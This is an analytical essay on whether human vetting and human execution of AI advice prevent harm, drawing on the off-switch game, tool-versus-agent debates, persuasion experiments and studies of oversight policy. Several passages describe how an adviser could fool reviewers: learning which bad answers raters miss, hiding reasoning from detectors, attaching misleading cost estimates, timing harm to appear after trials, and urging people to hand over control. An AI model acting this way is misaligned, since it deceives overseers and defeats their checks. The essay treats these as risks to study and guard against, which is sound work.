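OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Either way, someone found the mistake by vetting the manuscripts,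 before other mathematicians had much time to build on it.

That is a success for ordinary review, but nobody knows how many errors remain. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked, which make up more than half. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Infobae also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

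OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its February report on its attempts at ten research-level problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts are scarce, and the model produces manuscripts quickly. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 14 years to review the October release. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would at least have given the experts more time for the others.

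A Lean proof doesn't settle everything either. In September OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. But Lean had not checked the argument in the paper, so the Lean proof could not assure mathematicians that this argument was correct.

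So people still have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they care about. That is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof, because they need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. A proof checker also can't detect uncredited borrowing, since a borrowed argument is just as valid as a new one. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems, and the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word Lean uses for a missing step (Quartz, 2026). But experts who read the accompanying manuscript found that two of the most exciting results used earlier mathematicians' ideas without proper credit, according to Scientific American.

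### Whether people can check the answers that matter most

Nobody can write a formal proof that a new medicine is safe or that a treaty will hold. Yudkowsky argues that people will have no adequate check for the most important answers. His example is a "pivotal act", roughly an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. People would ask a powerful AI for a plan for one only because they couldn't devise it themselves, so the plan would depend on facts they don't know and affect a world they only partly understand. If they could foresee every effect by reading the plan, the AI must be weaker than they are in that field, and its plan wouldn't be enough to save the world.

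Yudkowsky uses the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody had yet discovered. He adds that an AI that understands its situation can choose its answers to deceive the people who inspect them, including about how clever it is.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote in a published reply that he dislikes the idea of a pivotal act and thinks the claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. An average computer scientist can recognise an important paper that she couldn't have written. Physicists who couldn't have invented quantum mechanics can see that it explains their measurements. A buyer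 who doesn't know how to design a graphics chip can run programs on a new one to learn whether it is good.

Yudkowsky asks whether a reviewer could foresee all the consequences, whereas Christiano asks whether she could tell good work from bad with the help of experiments and explanations. Christiano's standard is often enough in practice. Doctors prescribe medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what they do. The thirteenth-century owner of the air conditioner could likewise switch it on and feel the cold air. But he couldn't learn from a short trial in his house that some refrigerants destroy the ozone layer.

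*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of the disagreement about AI risk to whether solutions are generally easy to verify, as Christiano thinks they are. His critics have several counterexamples. Suppose a company pays a contractor for part of an app. To check the code formally, someone has to write down exactly what it should do, which can be as much work as writing the code. A buyer without expertise also doesn't know which questions to ask, such as whether another programmer could safely change the code later. Even experts can miss a subtle flaw. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

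Unlike Kempe, a hostile adviser would be trying to fool people, and most of Christiano's examples involve honest people checking other people's work. But he thinks building a chip that only looks useful would be much harder than building a useful one. If a second party explained why the chip was a fake, he argues, the buyer could follow the explanation more easily than the forger could have made the chip.

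Christiano's case is convincing for products that people can try out, if failures show up soon and do limited damage. Chips meet these conditions, and so do most phosphate doses in a test rig. His case is much weaker for a plan that people can carry out only once, or for a flaw that its designer has timed to appear after the trial. Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because he assumes people must accept or reject a powerful plan whole. If they can split it into parts and test each one, they may not need to foresee everything. He would reply that the danger could lie in how the parts combine. Neither man has an example of a superhuman plan that someone has tried to vet.

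### Advisers that learn what gets approved

Developers also train many advisers on people's ratings, so that answers people approve of become more common. The adviser then learns what persuades reviewers, which isn't always what is true. Yudkowsky stresses that raters make regular, predictable errors. A system that gets very good at earning high ratings will learn to give answers that raters mistakenly approve.

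Suppose a reviewer receives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and approves 95% of the good and 10% of the bad. She passes 865 answers, and 10 of them, or about 1.2%, are bad. Now suppose training on her verdicts leaves the number of bad answers at 100 but teaches the adviser which kinds of bad answer she misses, so that she approves 80 of the 100. She now passes 935 answers, and about 8.6% of those are bad. Her approval rate has gone up, so the adviser seems to have improved, and she can't tell from her own verdicts that it hasn't.

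Changing what the reviewers reward may not help. If they reward plans that sound likely to work, the adviser may propose effective plans that use unethical methods, while rewarding only plans that look ethical gives it an incentive to disguise unethical ones.

The usual reply is that a reviewer can check more than the conclusion. She can ask for the data and calculations behind a recommended dose, look at the options the adviser rejected, and confirm that the sources it cites exist. A separate auditing program could read records of the adviser's reasoning and answer her questions about them. A wrong recommendation then needs false evidence that survives inspection, which is harder to produce than a convincing paragraph.

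How much harder it is depends on the adviser. Suppose someone asks for a microbe that makes healthy bacon, and the adviser supplies a genome with a clear explanation of how it makes bacon. The explanation may be true and still leave out what else the microbe does. A full record of every design the adviser considered would be too long for anyone to read. A simple auditing program might miss a deception designed to get past it, and a very clever one might cooperate with the adviser. One suggested defence relies on deception taking extra computation, which people could detect from the electricity used, but a small deception might barely increase electricity use.

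Training can spoil this evidence as well. Yudkowsky points out that if developers penalise an AI whenever a detector finds a bad thought, they train it partly to have fewer bad thoughts and partly to have ones the detector can't find. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the auditor's findings and some reviewers' verdicts out of training. They can also rely more on evidence that the adviser doesn't help produce, such as the lead readings from the engineer's test pipes.

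## The case for keeping action in human hands

The city's own taps would give the engineer better evidence than her test pipes, but she can get it only by changing the city's water. The case for having a human carry out the advice starts from the fact that a recommendation harms nobody until someone acts on it by opening the valve, signing the prescription or transferring the money. This is true whether the recommendation came from a careless question, an honest error or a deliberate lie.

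Most advice has to go through one person or a small team, who can refuse to act on it whatever the source of the fault. A published forecast of a bank run is an exception, because it does its damage through thousands of depositors, and none of them can stop the others from withdrawing their money.

Advice can be dangerous even when the analysis behind it is right. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to test the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. A model may correctly diagnose that a chemical reactor has lost its cooling, then recommend a step that breaks a safety procedure, relies on a faulty sensor or comes too late. A reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would approve that advice. The framework therefore judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, and a model that isn't sure of the fault can still pass by telling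 the operator to wait, check or call someone. So far the framework covers two plants, a reactor and a distillation column.

### A map that doesn't drive

Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known version of the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. His example is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and stops there. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

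He calls software like this "tool AI" and says it works in two steps. The program calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. It then reports that action, its likely intermediate effects and the other options that scored well. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. He argues that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the step that follows, so they can replace the instruction to execute the action with an instruction to report it.

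Karnofsky's tool has no goal of its own, unlike the Oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe, which people have to contain. He therefore sees no reason to expect the tool to trick anyone, though it could misread a question and rank the wrong option first. He also prefers tools because they allow for feedback. If a team launches an all-powerful AI because a hundred experts have checked the argument that it is safe, he puts the chance of disaster above 90%, because "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". Yudkowsky disputed the idea of a safe tool in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, but people can value feedback whichever of them is right.

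### Changing one district first

Vetting gives the engineer a prediction about the city's water. By carrying out the advice in stages, she can replace the prediction with measurements.

Suppose the city has 20 districts of equal size, and a bad change in treatment takes six weeks to show up in tap samples. If she starts with one district, only a twentieth of the city drinks the worse water for those six weeks, instead of everyone. This limits the harm even if she never suspected the advice was wrong.

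If the advice is good, the trial makes 19 districts wait six weeks for better water. Let p be the chance that the advice is bad, h the harm that a bad change does to one district in six weeks, and b the benefit of a good change over the same time. Holding back the 19 districts avoids an expected harm of 19ph and gives up an expected benefit of 19(1 − p)b, so the trial is worthwhile if ph > (1 − p)b. If a bad change does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, she should run the trial first whenever the chance of bad advice is above 1 in 11. This assumes that six weeks of samples would show whether the change was good or bad, and that she could then go back to the old treatment.

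Samples from one district may mislead her. If the change releases lead in one home in 500 and she samples 100 taps at random, the chance that she misses every affected home is about 82% (0.998^100). Trying the change in the district with the most lead pipes would give the clearest warning but expose the people most at risk. A district of new houses would be safer, but she would learn very little there.

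She also has to stop when the readings turn bad, and the arithmetic doesn't account for how reliably people do that. She can make stopping easier by writing down beforehand which reading would make her go back. Otherwise she may explain away each bad sample as it arrives.

### Harm that comes late, all at once or for good

Starting small works only if the harm appears before the next stage. If the engineer adds a district every month and the lead takes a year to show, about a dozen districts will have the new water when the first bad readings come in. She could wait a year between districts, but she would need 19 years to reach the last one. An adviser that meant to do harm could exploit this delay by recommending something whose damage comes late. Misra and colleagues guard against a similar problem in their simulations. The plant's profile or the test's settings fix the minimum period over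 which the software follows an action's consequences, and the model under test cannot shorten it.

Some advice can't be tried on a small scale first. A man with plans for a garage fusion generator can build one and watch it run for years, but once he publishes the plans, everyone has them. A government can't test a currency devaluation in one town.

Stopping also does not undo harm that has already happened. The engineer can restore the old dose, but the children in the trial district have still drunk the lead. If the harm from even one trial is intolerable, preventing it depends on vetting the advice before anyone acts on it.

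In other work, stopping halfway is worse than finishing. A surgeon can't leave in the middle of an operation, and a reactor that is losing its cooling keeps heating up while the operator pauses to think.

### What the power to refuse is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a simple game to work out when a robot should let a person block it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It doesn't know U exactly, but its aim is to make the result as good as possible for her. It has three options:

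1. It can act at once, which gives her U.
2. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
3. It can tell her what it proposes and wait. She then lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

Write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The same formula works for an adviser. A utility manager who is deciding whether to put an engineer at the valve is comparing her judgement with two simpler policies, following all the advice and following none of it.

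Suppose 80% of the adviser's recommendations are each worth 10 to the city, and the other 20% each do damage worth 30. Following them all is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and following none is worth 0. An engineer who allows every good recommendation and blocks every bad one achieves 0.8 × 10 = 8, so her power to refuse adds Δ = 8 − 2 = 6. If she judges perfectly, Δ is never negative, however reliable the adviser is, because she steps in only when that helps. An engineer who approves everything achieves 2, the same as having no engineer, so her Δ is 0 and she only adds delay.

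To model a person who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). The number β measures how noisy her judgement is. Near 0 she is almost always right, and as β grows, her decisions approach coin tosses. For the same mix of recommendations, the formula gives:

| Noise, β | Good recommendations she allows | Bad recommendations she allows | Value of her power to refuse, Δ |
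|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 5% | 3.6 |
| 30 | 58% | 27% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 52% | 43% | −0.4 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | −1.0 |

The value falls because she lets more bad recommendations through and blocks more good ones. At β = 100 the city would do better to follow every recommendation without her. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

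If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π′(U) is how fast her willingness to allow an action rises with its value, U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her decisions closely follow U, and it is zero when her decisions have nothing to do with U. The second term is the value that would be lost if her overrides came at random. So when the adviser's advice is more reliably good, the person has to be a better judge for her veto to do more good than harm.

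This model of mistakes is optimistic because it makes her least likely to err when the stakes are highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic. The kind of error can matter more than the error rate. Suppose an engineer allows 95% of the good recommendations but blocks only 10% of the bad ones, because they come with persuasive explanations. She is right 78% of the time, and her veto is worth 0.2. A colleague who blocks every bad recommendation and half of the good ones is right only 60% of the time, but her veto is worth 2. When the harm from bad advice far exceeds the benefit from good advice, a utility should prefer the colleague.

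The game also leaves out the water engineer's main advantage, which is that she can decide again after each round of samples. Each round should make her judgement less noisy. The person in the game decides only once, before anything has happened, so her decision is a last act of vetting. Δ therefore understates the value of having a person carry out advice that can be tried in stages.

### The detector assistant at CERN

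*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an adviser for control-room staff at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The design is meant to keep the final decision with a person while the software does more of the work. The detector, the Fast Interaction Trigger, signals when particles have collided, and the larger ALICE experiment can't take physics data without it. When the detector goes wrong, the operator on shift has to work out quickly whether the cause is a communication glitch, a wrong setting or faulty hardware.

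In the pilot, the assistant would read sensor data, alarm histories and manuals, but could change nothing. Later, the designers would add "Quick Commands", which are buttons for procedures approved in advance, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. Each procedure would have fixed bounds on its settings. Every command would then have to get through three checks:

1. The software shows the button only to people whose role allows them to use it.
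2. The operator reads the assistant's reason for the command and a preview of the exact operations, then confirms it.
3. The software checks the state of the equipment and blocks the command if, for example, the particle beam is in an unexpected condition.

The operator's confirmation and the automatic limits catch different mistakes. If she confirmed a command without reading it, the limits would still restrict the assistant to approved procedures under approved conditions. But they would allow a permitted reset even if a failed board made it pointless, and she might notice that. If the designers removed the limits and kept the confirmation, only her reading of a preview, perhaps at three in the morning, could stop a bad command from reaching the detector.

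So the limits probably do more to prevent the worst outcomes. People still provide that protection, but they do it earlier, when they decide which procedures to approve. Approving procedures in advance resembles the low-bandwidth Oracle's list of permitted answers, so it counts more as choosing the question than as carrying out the answer.

Misra and colleagues add a rule that would suit such a system. The software's authority may shrink during an emergency, for instance if a sensor becomes unreliable, but a claim in the model's output that more is needed never increases it.

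The CERN assistant is a proposal, so nobody knows how often operators would refuse a command. One planned measure of success is fewer manual interventions per shift. Interventions would fall if the assistant prevented faults, but they might also fall if operators stopped paying attention.

### Following a plan without understanding it

A driver following a map's directions through an unfamiliar city turns the wheel, but the directions determine where the car goes. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, calls such drivers "appendages" of the tool. They also lose practice at finding their own way, so they become worse at noticing a bad route. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints the tool argument, imagines a program that prompts its user to press Enter for world peace, and two years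 later only the crickets are left.

But a person can stop a plan she doesn't understand if she can measure its results without the adviser's help and has set a limit in advance. The engineer may know little about mineral scale but can still restore the old dose when lead passes 0.010 milligrams per litre. A patient who doesn't know how a drug works can stop taking it when a rash appears. The user who presses Enter can't step in this way, because she has nothing to measure and can't undo the action.

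This reply fails if the harm comes from many people's actions together. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone arrives in 65 minutes. Then the map shows a very fast link between the two narrow roads, and everyone uses both of them. Each narrow road now takes 40 minutes, so the journey takes 80. A driver who ignores the map and takes a wide road needs 85. Every driver can time the trip and is free to refuse the map's route, but no one can shorten the trip by refusing alone. This is Braess's paradox, and Gwern notes that people regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it, especially in Los Angeles.

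Gwern also doubts that Google Maps has no goal. Google presumably keeps testing versions on its users to raise usage and advertising revenue, and drivers' behaviour feeds back into the system. He therefore calls the app a "secret agent".

A capable adviser might also recommend that people hand over the controls. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, points out that the best plan for a goal makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI itself. The last step the engineer carries out could then be connecting the adviser to the pumps. At least she would know what she was being asked to give up, so this recommendation would be easier to refuse than a dosing plan with a hidden flaw.

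### The pressure to remove the human step

Even a person who does this job well takes time, and a competitor may decide to do without one. Gwern's argument rests partly on Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. Suppose an adviser takes 50 minutes to produce a plan, and a person takes another 50 to approve it and carry it out. Removing the person would halve the total time. If a better adviser takes only one minute, removing the person would cut the total from 51 minutes to one. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the adviser improves.

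Her contribution may shrink at the same time. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the program but still added a lot by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human errors, including clicks on the wrong square. In the off-switch game's terms, Δ had become negative. Gwern also expects agents to give better answers than tools, because a system that can run experiments and choose its own data learns more than one that waits for people to supply data.

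Karnofsky replies that a programmer who unleashes an agent to gain power is already ignoring ordinary caution and would hardly bother with any other safety method. Karnofsky would rely on security measures to stop such people. That is a fair answer about a reckless rival, but much of the pressure to build agents comes from ordinary customers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes laboratories' efforts to build agents to business sense and user demand.

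Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, thinks the competition argument favours Oracles. He argues that someone will always be tempted to build a stronger and less safe system, however good the safe one is, so people will eventually have to agree on a limit. An honest Oracle would be a good place to stop, because it could help them invent technology and even design its successor. Outside inspectors would also have a chance of verifying compliance with a rule that allows advanced AIs only to "output pixels onto a screen". And a rogue employee would probably find it harder to turn an Oracle into an agent than to delete the safeguards from an existing agent.

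Byrnes marked the post as low confidence and assumed that someone would first work out how to make Oracles honest. In 2022 he added a note that it contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. Several of the post's arguments are still reasonable, but the rule is less clear than it looks. As one commenter objected, people can technically remain in the loop without making much difference. The CERN plan moves from reading data to one-click commands in steps that each seem sensible, and a company under pressure could defend the next step the same way.

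The strength of that pressure depends on the business. A high-frequency trading firm that has a person approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. A water utility usually has no competitor supplying the same houses, so it can make a change in one district and wait for the water samples before making it in others.

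## The case that the human only delays harm

A water utility can employ slow, careful people at all three checkpoints, but there are two separate arguments that they would still only delay harm. The argument from capability concerns advisers that plan far better than anyone who reads their plans. Giving reviewers more time wouldn't help them judge a plan that is beyond human understanding. The argument from institutions concerns the offices where people review advice, and it applies even to a credit score. A simple, honest scoring program can still do harm if the clerk who should catch its mistakes has two minutes for each case.

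### Why a planner isn't a map

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that the comparison with Google Maps leaves out the difficult parts. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a program looking for a cure for cancer would have far more possibilities to search. It would need shortcuts to decide which plans to consider, so its answer would depend on the shortcuts as well as on the goal. In his example, anyone can work out what a given sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers needed about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

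Reporting the plan is hard too. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. An adviser's reasons for recommending a DNA sequence for a cancer drug may be just as long. People could still test the advice by playing the move or making the drug, but they could not judge it beforehand.

A designer might therefore reward the adviser for plans that people understand, but must then define success. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. An adviser rewarded when the patient's beliefs turn out to be accurate can tell him that he will die soon and that nothing will help. He despairs and takes his own life, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. An adviser rewarded for the outcome may tell him something false that leads him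 to the right treatment, and one rewarded for his happiness may talk him into taking drugs.

Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe adviser takes much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He wrote that he had tried to work out exactly what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions and had made little progress, but he didn't conclude that human approval is worthless.

### Searching for a plan that works

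Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in 2021, in conversations with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. Ngo suggested a system that writes plans for people to read but carries none of them out. Yudkowsky replied that if a superintelligence designs microscopic machines, there is no obvious difference between the system sending the DNA instructions to a laboratory itself and a person reading them and retyping them into an email. In his view, any search powerful enough to find such a plan is dangerous, whoever carries the plan out.

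*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post in the form of a dialogue with John Wentworth, explains this claim with an imaginary list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans fail, and most of those that work involve gaining money, equipment or influence, because these help with almost any goal. Most ways of gaining them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan can cure cancer without respecting them. The list has no goals of its own, but an adviser that honestly read out the top entry would probably be giving people a harmful plan.

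The dialogue gives two reasons to doubt that people could inspect the plans and reject the harmful ones. They might not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and they might have to read a vast number before finding a good one. An invented example shows how much the results of a review depend on the proportion of good plans. Suppose that only one workable plan in a million is good, and that a reviewer approves every good plan but also, by mistake, one bad plan in 10,000. She will approve about 100 bad plans for each good one. If half the workable plans are good, she will approve only one bad plan for every 10,000 good ones.

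Nobody knows the true proportion, and no adviser picks plans at random. A language model trained on human writing will mostly suggest the sort of plan people suggest, which should help. The dialogue leaves open whether training an adviser to give reasonable-looking plans would make things better or worse, because some of those plans might only look reasonable.

A 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, applies the claim to AI that could greatly speed up science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. People have to specify such a task by its outcome, and the AI has to get past many unforeseen obstacles. The report argues that the AI will therefore, in effect, choose actions for the sake of the outcome. The AI will also have to learn new facts and skills along the way, so its abilities will change while people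 are relying on it. This description fits an AI running the whole project more closely than one answering scientists' questions, since the scientists could deal with many of the obstacles themselves, but it fits the second kind better as the scientists hand more of those obstacles over to it.

### Chess, cancer and the galaxy

A comment under the post, evidently by Ngo, replaces "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs have been beating grandmasters for decades without seizing any resources. Ngo is willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. The other tasks fall in between, and the post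 gives no reason why curing cancer should be more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

Some commenters defended the argument even for chess. They said a powerful enough system that cared only about beating the grandmaster could drug him, or could advise its user to ask him how his trip to Madrid went, hinting that the user knows about an affair and will reveal it if he wins. Ngo replied that everyone agrees an arbitrarily powerful system would be dangerous. He wanted to know how dangerous the first AI able to do each task would be.

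Another commenter guessed that tasks are safer the easier they are and the more isolated they are from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably prove it. Building a large company is hard and involves customers, rivals and governments. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. No one in the discussion had an answer. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts fit the guess about isolated problems but are weak evidence about cancer.

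Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher who joined the conversations, took a position between the two. He argued that a plan people carry out can kill everyone only if it is too complicated for them to notice where it is leading. Having people carry out plans therefore raises the level of ability at which an AI's advice becomes deadly, but doesn't remove the danger. Yudkowsky replied that plans too weak to have superhuman consequences are about as useful as a rock. That may be true for someone who needs to save the world from other AIs, but a utility with lead in its water or a hospital choosing between two drugs can benefit greatly from advice that has only local effects.

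The argument from capability also leaves people one check, which is choosing the question. If the danger lies in searching for an extremely strong plan, people can avoid it by not asking for one. Yudkowsky thinks somebody will have to ask, because otherwise a less careful group will soon build an AI that kills everyone. That is a reason to expect people to give up this check, but it doesn't show that the check fails when they use it.

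### Choosing answers for their truth or for their effects

An adviser can work around the manager who reviews its answers only if her reaction affects which answer it gives. Suppose it has two plans for reducing lead. The honest plan would succeed 90% of the time if the utility carried it out, but it is expensive, and the manager would accept it only half the time. The other plan would succeed 60% of the time, and the manager is certain to accept it because it comes with a misleading cost estimate. An adviser that ranks plans by how well they would work if carried out picks the honest one. If it also counts the chance that the manager accepts each plan, it picks the misleading one, because the honest plan's overall chance of success falls to 45% while the other's stays at 60%.

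The counterfactual Oracle and the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose are attempts to build an adviser whose training rewards accuracy and ignores what people do with its answers. If either works, the reviewer still has to catch ordinary errors and hidden hazards, but not a plan designed to get past her.

Critics reply that the separation won't last. Users who notice a manipulative plan will correct the system. After enough corrections, the plans that remain are the ones users didn't object to, so users' reactions are shaping the answers again. The defence depends on developers keeping those reactions out of training, even when customers complain. It also doesn't prevent a true answer from leading to disaster, as with the design for the garage fusion generator.

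Yudkowsky accepted part of this reply. He said that a planner that dealt only with hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he said it would be very close to a dangerous agent, since someone could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation and connect its output to something that acts.

### Outtalking the reviewer

Informal role-plays in which someone playing a confined AI tries to talk its keeper into releasing it are weak evidence about how well a reviewer would resist a persuasive adviser. The best evidence so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first two, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader,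 and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Most of them spent eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, and then returned.

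| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

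The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

When someone vets advice by discussing it with the adviser, the adviser can make claims far faster than she can check them, and she may be more persuaded the more claims it makes. In the experiment, knowing the subject helped only a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. Limiting the length of answers, as with the low-bandwidth Oracle, looks more useful, though the restricted AI still changed people's views about as much as a coached debater did.

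But the participants were rating policies, which have no agreed right answer and which nobody could test during the conversation. Good arguments may also justify a change of opinion, so the size of the shift doesn't measure how badly the AI misled anyone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI could persuade the water engineer to disregard a lead reading from her own test pipes. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, which few people would tell an adviser to do. The result applies most directly to advice that a reviewer can judge only by argument, such as the plan to reorganise an economy.

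### Deciding one proposal in five

Many reviewers approve bad advice without ever having a conversation with the adviser, because they have too many cases, too little information about each one, or no real power to refuse. These problems can affect every checkpoint. A caseworker in a benefits office may use a form whose questions a software company wrote, have five minutes to vet each recommendation, and need her supervisor's signature to depart from it.

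The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described the underlying problem in their 1997 article *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information. In their model, a manager makes her own choice if she has studied a proposal. Otherwise, she follows her better-informed subordinate's recommendation, as long as their interests are close enough.

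Suppose an adviser sends a manager 100 proposals and she has time to study only 20. She has formal authority over all 100, but the adviser effectively decides the other 80. Suppose also that the proposals have the same mix as the recommendations in the earlier off-switch example, so 80 would each bring the city a benefit of 10 and 20 would each do damage of 30. She will find and block about four bad proposals among the 20 she studies. Averaged over all 100 proposals, her power to refuse is then worth 1.2 per proposal, a fifth of the 6 it would be worth if she had time to study them all.

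Approving a proposal unread is worth 2 on average and blocking it is worth 0, so the reviewer is being sensible, not lazy, when she approves without reading. This holds unless more than a quarter of the proposals are bad. Making the adviser more reliable therefore gives her more reason to approve its proposals unread, including the bad ones that remain.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and companies often buy AI advisers because they have too many cases and too little time. The economists also saw a benefit in the shift, because employees put more effort into proposals that their boss is unlikely to overrule. An organisation that gives real authority to software has less reason to expect this benefit.

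"Speed bump" slightly understates the manager's role, because she does stop some harm. She can stop more by choosing which 20 proposals to study. If she can tell from summaries which proposals have the highest stakes, the fifth she studies may include most of the possible damage. It won't if she picks at random, or if the adviser writes the summaries and gets the stakes wrong.

### Cover for the system

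The manager's presence can also make people less careful elsewhere. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. The weakest policies restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone. Others emphasize that officials may use their own discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" human involvement, a term Washington State uses in its facial recognition rules.

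Green argues that most research finds people unable to do the job these policies give them. He also argues that the policies themselves cause harm, because a government that wants to use an inaccurate or unfair algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output and avoid the question of whether to use it at all. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official.

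Suppose a welfare agency adopts a faulty tool it would otherwise have rejected, because a caseworker will check each recommendation. If she stops four of 20 harmful recommendations, the other 16 hurt people whom the tool would otherwise never have affected. Removing her while the agency keeps the tool would increase the harm, but promising her review also increased it, because the agency would not otherwise have adopted the tool. The removal test misses the harm caused by adoption because it holds everything except the checkpoint fixed. How often agencies adopt tools for this reason is uncertain. A survey of policies can establish that human review makes a tool permissible, but not how many agencies would have gone without the tool.

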